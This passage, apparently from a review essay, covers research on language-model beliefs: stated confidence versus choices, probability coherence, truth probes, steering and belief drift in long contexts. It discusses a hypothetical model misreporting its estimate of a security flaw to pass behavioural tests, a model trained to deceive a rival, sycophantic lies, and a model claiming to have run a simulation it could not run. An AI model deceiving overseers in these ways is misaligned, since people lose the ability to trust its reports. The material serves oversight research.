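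A harder test was to fit the formula on two of the three framings (say, thresholds and bets) and predict choices in the third, then do the same with domains, and then with both at once. For the best models, AUROC stayed close to 1. This makes it less likely that z is just a vague impression, such as "this patient looks unwell", because that impression would have to affect medical choices in the same way that a different impression affects bets on werewolves.

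For the best models, an overseer can predict choices almost as well from the single stated probability as from the other fifteen answers together. The stated probability had over 90% of their predictive power, measured as concordance above chance (0.5). For example, if the other fifteen answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. In weak models, the stated probability predicted the choices much less well.

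Concordance depends only on the order of cases, so a model that acted only at far too high a probability could still score well. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the probability at which each of three models switched its choice with the threshold the prompt implied. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to following its instructions, and the framing made little difference. The weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, switched at different points in different framings, and models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet. Such a model might state a probability of 25%, agree to screen at a 20% threshold, and then decline the matching four-to-one bet.

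That refusal may not be irrational, since a cautious person might also refuse. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. In their view, one graded state influences all of a model's answers, but each kind of question converts that state into an answer on a different scale.

The prompts also told the models to reason before answering. A strong model may therefore work out a new probability in every reply and compare it with the threshold. If so, the model has a stable way of estimating rather than a stored probability. An overseer could still predict its choices as long as the estimates were similar across replies, but a separate experiment found that different lines of reasoning about the same case can lead to different probabilities.

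### When choices depart from stated confidence

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of an illness in one context and for a diagnosis in another. They knew which patients were ill, so they could check the stated probabilities against the truth, which Smolin and Wilder's main test does not do. If a stated probability reflects all the information the model has, the diagnosis should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model says 30% for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses twenty of them as ill. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the model's diagnoses used information that the stated probability left out.

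This happened in all sixteen combinations of four medical tasks and four model set-ups. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5–6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The choices generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear violation among the sixteen combinations. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on the z they inferred from all sixteen answers, and found that it left little unexplained in capable models. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from how models report their beliefs rather than from the beliefs themselves, although the two studies used different models and measures.

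Other studies found larger gaps between models' stated confidence and their choices. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs and concluded that confidence and action don't align. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models that could decline to answer. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. A model that is 70% confident loses two points on average by answering. Models mostly kept answering when penalties were high, although their stated confidence was informative enough that a simple rule based on it would have avoided large losses.

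This result may conflict less than it seems to with the finding that the strongest models follow the threshold they are given, because the two situations differ. Declining a bet on a patient is an ordinary answer, whereas declining to answer goes against much of what developers and leaderboards reward. The study points to training methods and leaderboard practices as the reason models ignore the risk. If that is right, the models have usable degrees of belief that a habit of answering overrides, and a developer would need to change the habit.

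It is also unclear what a stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If a stated confidence is partly a forecast of what the model will do next, it will predict choices well without being much of a belief about the world. This problem may be smaller for Smolin and Wilder, who asked about outside events, such as a patient's illness, rather than about the model's own answers.

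A model's explanation of a choice seems to be even less reliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models choose as if they had consistent, probabilistic priorities among the attributes of their options, but their explanations only partly identify which attributes drive their decisions. Someone who relies on a strong model's estimate of 25% should be more careful with the reasons given for it.

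### Breaking the rules of probability

Degrees of belief should also be consistent with one another. The probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 100%, and rain with thunder can't be more likely than rain. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models often broke such rules, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When they asked models for the same judgement repeatedly, the answers varied most in the middle of the scale and least near 0% and 100%, as people's do.

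Counting broken rules doesn't show how badly a model breaks them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a measure based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that wins whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this to forecasts of next-day stock returns. In one case the model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either of the two. Someone could buy a $1 ticket on each of the first two events for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a ticket that pays $1 on "either" for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.3 cents however the stock moved.

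Andrews and Sarkar report the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. This equals the furthest any stated probability has to move in the smallest correction that makes the whole set coherent. Across fifteen models, asked about each event in a separate session, the average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, or from about 0.2 to about 20 percentage points. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all fourteen events in one prompt, its incoherence almost vanished. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased incoherence, in some cases tenfold.

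*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found that models are more coherent when related questions share a conversation. It tested three models on thirty sets of questions about future events. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 35% to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date and 88% to no such event, which add up to more than 100%. Gemini also gave 60% to Russia holding at least 70% of the Donbas but 80% to Russia holding at least 75%, although the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. For nearly every combination of model and probability rule, over half of the sets contained a violation. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, violations fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

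Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent representation shared across separate conversations. The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the researchers counted any deviation as a violation. Giving 50% and 51% for opposite outcomes would therefore fail, just as giving 35% and 88% would. They also sampled tokens partly at random, so a model could fail by giving slightly different answers to the same question. GPT-OSS-120B would often fail by this standard too, since its incoherence was at least 0.1 percentage points in 48 of 100 cases. Coherent answers within one chat don't prove that a model has a belief either, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%.

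Newer models can be coherent across separate conversations. *Latent Coherence* tested the law of total probability with every question in a separate call, and found average gaps of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. These models are stronger than the three Filbry and colleagues tested, but the task was also easier in one respect. Each prompt contained the records the model needed, so all the calls started from the same evidence, whereas a question about Taiwan requires the model to recall the evidence itself.

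The same study asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from incoherent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average, by about six or seven percentage points near the middle of the scale. GLM's errors mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Much of Gemini's error persisted under every wording, so asking again would not remove it.

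### Changing a degree of belief on evidence

The rules of probability also determine how far evidence should move a belief. Bayes' theorem, in its simplest form, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Suppose a reader's favourite author is either Jane Austen or Shakespeare, and a model treats the remark "I prefer reading social observers" as four times as likely from an Austen fan. The remark should then multiply its odds on Austen by four.

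*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared such expected shifts with actual ones in base models of up to about 15 billion weights. The two correlated more closely in larger models, but all the models shifted too little. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four typically only doubled them. *BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) found in models of 3 to 70 billion weights that larger ones were better at inferring a hidden variable from accumulating evidence, but that this didn't reliably improve their predictions.

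Reasoning makes a large difference when the calculation is explicit. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the properties of four invented proteins and one measurement, and asked which protein the measurement came from. The correct probability for the leading candidate was 96.7%. Gemma gave 64.3% without reasoning and exactly 96.7% with it. On a harder version that needs a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running one, though it had no means to, and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. With access to Python, it ran the simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. Because the prompts supplied all the facts, these results show how well the models calculate with probabilities but are little evidence of what the models already believed.

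A model can sometimes perform better when it departs from Bayes' theorem. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured how far each update deviated from the theorem, a quantity called the "information processing gap". Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the final task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong, so exact calculation from it carries those errors into the result. A model could therefore become less useful as it becomes more coherent.

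### Predictable but incoherent

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears once we separate predictability from coherence. People break the rules of probability, and we still predict what they will do from what they believe. The same could be true of a model that always states probabilities five points too high. If its underlying degrees of belief were 25% for kidney disease and 75% for no kidney disease, it would state 30% and 80%. These add up to 110%, so anyone could make a Dutch book against it. Yet its answers and choices might all follow from one underlying number, and Smolin and Wilder's method would predict them well. Yamin and colleagues measured both properties and found that models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on the probability rules.

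The property an overseer needs depends on how they use the numbers. Predicting whether a model will recommend a screening test requires only a single number that orders the model's choices correctly. If the overseer instead estimates the risk of an accident by asking a model about each step and multiplying the answers, the probabilities must be consistent with each other across separate calls. There is good evidence that a single number correctly orders strong models' choices within the kinds of problem Smolin and Wilder tested. The evidence that probabilities are consistent across calls varies a great deal between models, even recent ones.

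Each of those problems had one yes-or-no unknown and called for one decision, but an agent that spends a day on a software project makes many connected choices about questions nobody has stated. Smolin and Wilder name such tasks as the next thing to test.

Beliefs can be coherent but inaccurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Across their fifteen models, coherence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, but the models differed about a hundredfold in coherence and only slightly in accuracy.

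Coherence also doesn't show that a model is honest. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that some code has a security flaw, but reports 5% and makes every choice as if its estimate were 5%. The inferred z would be close to 5%. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport and still pass their tests. A model that misreported only in words would be easier to catch, because its choices would still follow the 60% estimate.

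## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

A model that misreports its degree of belief, and makes its choices match the report, can pass any test based on its answers and choices. Its real estimate may still be present in its activations, where a probe might be able to read it. Most research on probes tests whether a model treats a given statement as true or false, which is simpler than measuring a degree of belief.

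### How to build a truth probe

Researchers begin by labeling a few hundred or a few thousand short statements as true or false, with about half of them true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France." They ran each statement through a model and saved a layer's activations at the last token, the full stop, because only the activations at that position can depend on the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights and 32 layers, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement.

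The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations, with each activation's average over all the statements subtracted, and w is the list of the probe's weights. With only two numbers in each list, h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5) would give a sum of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Training adjusts w, but not the language model, until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. If we picture each statement as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, w is an arrow through that space, called the truth direction, and the probe assigns higher probabilities to statements further along it.

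Researchers then test the probe on statements outside its training data, ideally about a new topic, since a probe trained on cities may only have learned something about cities. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). An AUROC near 0 means the probe rates almost every true statement below the false ones, so its ratings are closely related to truth but in the wrong direction.

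To test whether probes themselves create the distinction between true and false statements, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, whereas all four scored 1 with the original weights. The probes were therefore reading something the model had learned.

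Early results suggested that an overseer might be able to find one truth direction using easy statements and use it to read the model's view on anything. In *The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on statements about several subjects. The probes then accurately judged statements about another subject, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Marks and Tegmark soon found that a linear probe like the one above was enough, and that truth directions carried over between topics and sentence structures.

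### Searching for truth without labels

This plan needs labels, and people can only label statements whose truth they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, and CCS searches for a probe whose readings fit that fact, without using any information about which one it is.

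The most obvious difference between the texts is their last word, so CCS first subtracts from each "Yes" text the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a linear probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min{p(yes), p(no)}]².

The first term penalises the probe when its two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises it when neither probability is close to 0, since otherwise a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss. If the probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its negation, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 and gets 0.85, which counts as a yes.

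That 0.85 is not a degree of belief, because training pushes the probe towards confident outputs however unsure the model is. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to almost nothing. At best, CCS can identify which answer the model favours.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt only about half as much as that of the models' own answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to lead the model into further mistakes. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. We would expect this if the misleading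 text changed the model's words but not its beliefs. However, the text had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would satisfy their formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its two readings would always add up to 1 and one of them would be 0, so its loss would be zero.

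They also proved that reversing both readings on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected. So if a probe reads truth, then for any other list of answers there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

The proofs show that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the probe had to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many runs of CCS separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, from Alice, an expert whom everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

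The consistency rule may contribute little to CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a finding that a standard method for locating the largest variation in data, which uses no logical rule, is 97–98% as effective as CCS. This would explain why CCS picks up whatever differs most prominently between the texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial fix that groups similar texts and adjusts the activations within each group to reduce the influence of distractions like Alice.

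### What "not" does to a truth direction

Probes trained on labeled statements had problems too. Levinstein and Herrmann, the philosophers who later set out the four requirements for an internal belief, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for the model LLaMA 30B. They trained the probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned a property that coincides with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

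Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found two relevant directions in the activations: a general truth direction, and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. In simplified form, the readings look like this:

| Statement | General truth direction | Negation-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | −1 | −1 |
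| Paris is not in Australia (true) | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 |

The two columns are identical for the statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those statements could use either direction or a mix of both. If it puts a third of its weight on the general direction and two thirds on the other, it will give the true negated statement a score of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and the false one +1/3, which is backwards. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem, because only the general direction fits all four rows.

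Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements without "not" worked almost perfectly on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements. They handled both kinds only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the negation-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The pair of directions therefore seems to be a stage in the computation. This makes sense if the model first retrieves where Paris is and needs a few more layers to apply the "not".

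Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failures on negation to the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient threshold. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the most capable model they tested. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that a probe trained and tested on negated statements did as well as one trained and tested on the originals. They concluded instead that the probe was at fault. The two results are compatible, because a model may represent whether a negated statement is true along a different direction from the one it uses for plain statements. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, its representation would be accurate but not uniform.

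### One truth direction or many

Azizian and colleagues looked for a direction shared across seven tasks, including general knowledge, biology questions and arithmetic. Their probes used the activations at the end of a model's own answer to predict whether that answer was right. Probes transferred well between similar sets of general-knowledge questions, but for most other combinations of training and test tasks, they did much worse than a probe trained on the test task itself. Probes trained on the other six tasks together still did worse.

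Azizian and colleagues also compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. They call such directions nearly orthogonal (at right angles), although a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. When they limited each probe to a few of the 3,584 activations, the probes for most pairs of tasks had less than 15% of their activations in common.

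Cosine similarity can also be misleading because it ignores how much each activation varies. Suppose one activation varies between −10 and 10 and another only between −0.1 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. Yet they nearly always agree, because the first activation contributes up to 10 to each probe's weighted sum and the second at most 0.3. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an adjusted similarity that gives less weight to activations that hardly vary. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

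Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes almost completely missed sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But an expert's view is some evidence, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind, in which case the probe would be right to find no lie.

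A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each, including the sycophantic answers. So a general direction exists, even though training on a single kind of truth doesn't find it. When Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for one kind of truth and were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specialised within the same model. This fits Azizian and colleagues' own finding that a single probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes.

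Knowing that a general direction exists is of limited use to an overseer. The joint probe caught sycophantic lies because its training data contained them, so it might miss a new kind of lie. Post-training can make the problem worse. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models.

### When the text looks unfamiliar

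Haller and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity still distinguishes true statements from false ones after changes that preserve their meaning. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in score could not come from applying an old probe to new text. They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens in the text.

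Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. In nearly all of the ten models, scores fell as the altered statements became less familiar. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set. It was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent for Gemma 3 4B, which goes against the hope that larger models have steadier representations. Translation lowered the scores even though the translated text was no less probable under the model.

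These results count against stable beliefs, since a typing error doesn't change where Paris is. But some of the changes may have made the sentences hard to read. A person who can't read a garbled sentence won't judge it correctly, and we wouldn't conclude that their knowledge of geography is fragile. The results for French and Spanish are harder to explain this way, unless the models were weak in those languages or the automatic translations contained errors.

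Even a clear instruction can change a model's truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two settings were almost at right angles in some layers, and probes trained without the question did much worse when it was added. Different wordings of the question, however, gave closely aligned directions. A model may therefore process a sentence differently when it has to judge it than when it only reads it. An overseer who trains a probe on plain statements can't assume that the same direction applies to a chatbot's answers.

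### What a failed probe means

When a probe works on one kind of text but fails on another, there are three possible explanations. The model may have no belief about the new statements. It may have a belief that the probe misses, because the model encodes it along another direction or in another layer. Or the probe may have been detecting something other than truth that coincided with truth in the probe's training data.

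Training a new probe in the setting where the old one failed helps distinguish these explanations. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the statement was true, which the first probe had missed.

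If the new probe also fails, the model may have no belief to find. Equations with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", are a likely case because a small model may not have computed the answer by the time it reaches the full stop. But the probe's failure wouldn't prove that the belief is absent, since the model could store the information at an earlier token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

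*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how easily a probe can detect something other than its intended target. Zolfaghari trained pairs of models, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers, and then trained probes to tell the two models' activations apart. The probes did so almost perfectly, but their scores fell to near chance when the questions were paraphrased. The additional training also left a strong trace in the activations whether the answers were correct or wrong. The near-perfect scores alone could have been mistaken for evidence of a general signature of dishonesty.

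Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, proves that some training data cannot settle what a probe reads. The proof uses a game in which the model sees a secret number, 0 or 1. It should tell an ally the true number and tell a rival the other one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies. The true number and the answer that the game requires are the same in every example, so a probe for truth and a probe for the required answer are one and the same probe. With a rival, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, and therefore

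AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

If the probe scores 0.1 as a detector of truth in conversations with rivals, it scores 0.9 as a detector of the required answer. A probe for the required answer would produce this low score, but a researcher who saw only the 0.1 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. The problem has the same structure as the negation problem, with the rival in place of the word "not".

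The solution is again to train the probe on both kinds of conversation, so that the required answer isn't always the true one. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it deceived the rival every time. In the final layer, the probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, while the one trained on both kinds scored 1.000, so the true number could still be read from that layer.

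The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many training examples, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the probe may have read a copy of the prompt rather than anything we would call a belief. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This is evidence against simple copying, though no model in that version reliably deceived the rival. Training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which an overseer may not have.

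Jayabahu found another problem with training a new probe for every setting. Across 14 variants of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, new probes trained on conversations with allies scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe, trained once and applied to all the variants, scored from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from the new probes. Researchers testing whether a belief is stable should therefore report both results, because training new probes can create apparent differences and reusing one can miss real changes.

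### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers test for use, the last of the four criteria, by steering the model. They add a multiple of the truth direction to its activations as it runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides some of the best evidence, from a study of when models retract a wrong answer they have just given. A probe's reading of the model's internal activity predicted retraction better than the facts did. Models tended to retract answers that the probe read as false and keep those it read as true, even when the reading was factually wrong. This is how a belief should work, since people act on their beliefs even when they are mistaken. Steering the internal activity towards "true" suppressed retraction, and steering it towards "false" made retraction much more likely. A model steered towards "false" would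 first give more information that could be used to check the answer, such as a person's birthplace.

Other attempts at steering have had weaker results. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along specialised directions, the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one rose by only about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones, which would make it useful for reading the model but not for correcting it. In Jayabahu's game, the probe that read the truth perfectly was similarly poor at changing behaviour. When the true number was 1, steering along the probe's direction made the reward-trained Gemma model answer the rival truthfully at most twice in a thousand attempts.

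Even successful steering is limited evidence. Jayabahu points out that adding the same push every time might only make a model more likely to say "yes" or "1". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to emotion-like states in models, describes a change in behaviour under steering as a weak form of use. Such a change shows that the state has effects, but not that these effects fit together as an emotion's effects would. The same limit applies to belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, the altered state should change the model's advice, not just its statements about umbrellas.

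A similar gap exists between what a probe reads and what a model reports. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model built for forecasting. The probes were substantially better calibrated than the model's own forecasts, so events they rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. The model may have better-calibrated degrees of belief than it reports. But just as we can learn that a friend's "90% sure" means about 70%, a probe trained on known outcomes can learn to correct a model's overconfidence, even if the model has no better-calibrated beliefs.

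*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) gives the most favourable overall assessment. Mendozza and Søgaard tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. In large models, the probes distinguished true from false statements well, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly good for single attention heads, the units within each layer that carry information from one token to another. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

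Their results conflict less with the failures of other probes than they first appear to. Ying and colleagues also found that training on varied data produces directions that work across subjects, and most of the failures involve probes trained on one narrow kind of text. The moderate coherence is more worrying for oversight. A probe could be right about most individual statements and still give readings for related statements that can't all be true, and the overseer would not know which to trust. A state could also meet all four criteria on isolated statements and still change mid-conversation.

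## How beliefs shift as a conversation grows

Most of the tests so far question a model in a fresh chat or after a short piece of added text. An assistant in daily use may get the same question after an hour of discussion, or with a whole book in its context. Testers need to know whether results from fresh chats still hold in these longer contexts.

### Positions after debate, persuasion and reading

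In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's position on a question, gave the model something to discuss or read, and then asked the question again with all of that text still in its context.

The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might be unsafe to answer. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether to let street artists hold a loud performance without all the permits they need. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion discussions, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position, using facts, moral values, social norms, empathy or the views of respected people.

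The reading tests used 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control. The model either read up to 80,000 words from one of 14 books, reports and speeches, half conservative and half progressive, or researched the work on the web. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column is for persuasion with facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
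|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

All six models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Geng and colleagues also asked the models to act, either by saying what they would do in a situation or by using software tools. After debate, GPT-5 changed 40.6% of its actions, a smaller share than for its stated positions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its actions, a larger share than for its stated positions. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions, so an overseer who only asked for its opinion would have missed most of the change.

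The measure of action is rough, though. Another model, GPT-5-mini, assigned each action to one of two positions. In one test, an agent at a border checkpoint refused entry to an applicant who had no documents, and GPT-5-mini counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official who favoured looser controls might have applied the same rule. In the street-artist dilemma, a model approved the performance subject to a long list of conditions, and GPT-5-mini counted this simply as approval. Some of the recorded changes may therefore not reflect a change of view.

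### Noise and reasonable changes of mind

Random token choice alone can make a model answer the same question differently the second time. If a model chooses one of two options with probability p, two separate answers differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

If a model gives one of two answers with probability p, two independent samples of its answer will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is about 26% at p = 0.85 and reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5. Geng and colleagues ran each discussion with three random seeds, but they had no control in which they asked again without the added text. Claude Sonnet 4's 24.9% shift after debate could therefore be noise if the model gave its preferred answer only about 85% of the time. It may well have been that undecided, because the researchers had picked questions on which models disagree. GPT-5's 72.7% shift after persuasion is too far above 50%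 for noise to explain it.

Two of the reading results serve as a rough control for the effect of asking the same questions twice. GPT-5 changed only 2.0% of its answers after reading Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and the same share after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Repeated asking therefore can't explain much of the 31.4% that it changed after *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative policy programme. Positions also tended to move towards the politics of the text, whereas noise alone would shift a mostly progressive model in a conservative direction whatever it read, because more of its answers start out progressive.

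In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng cites statistical tests as evidence that the belief shifts are systematic. But the main tests in the original study look for differences between models and between persuasion techniques. Those differences could arise simply because some models are noisier than others.

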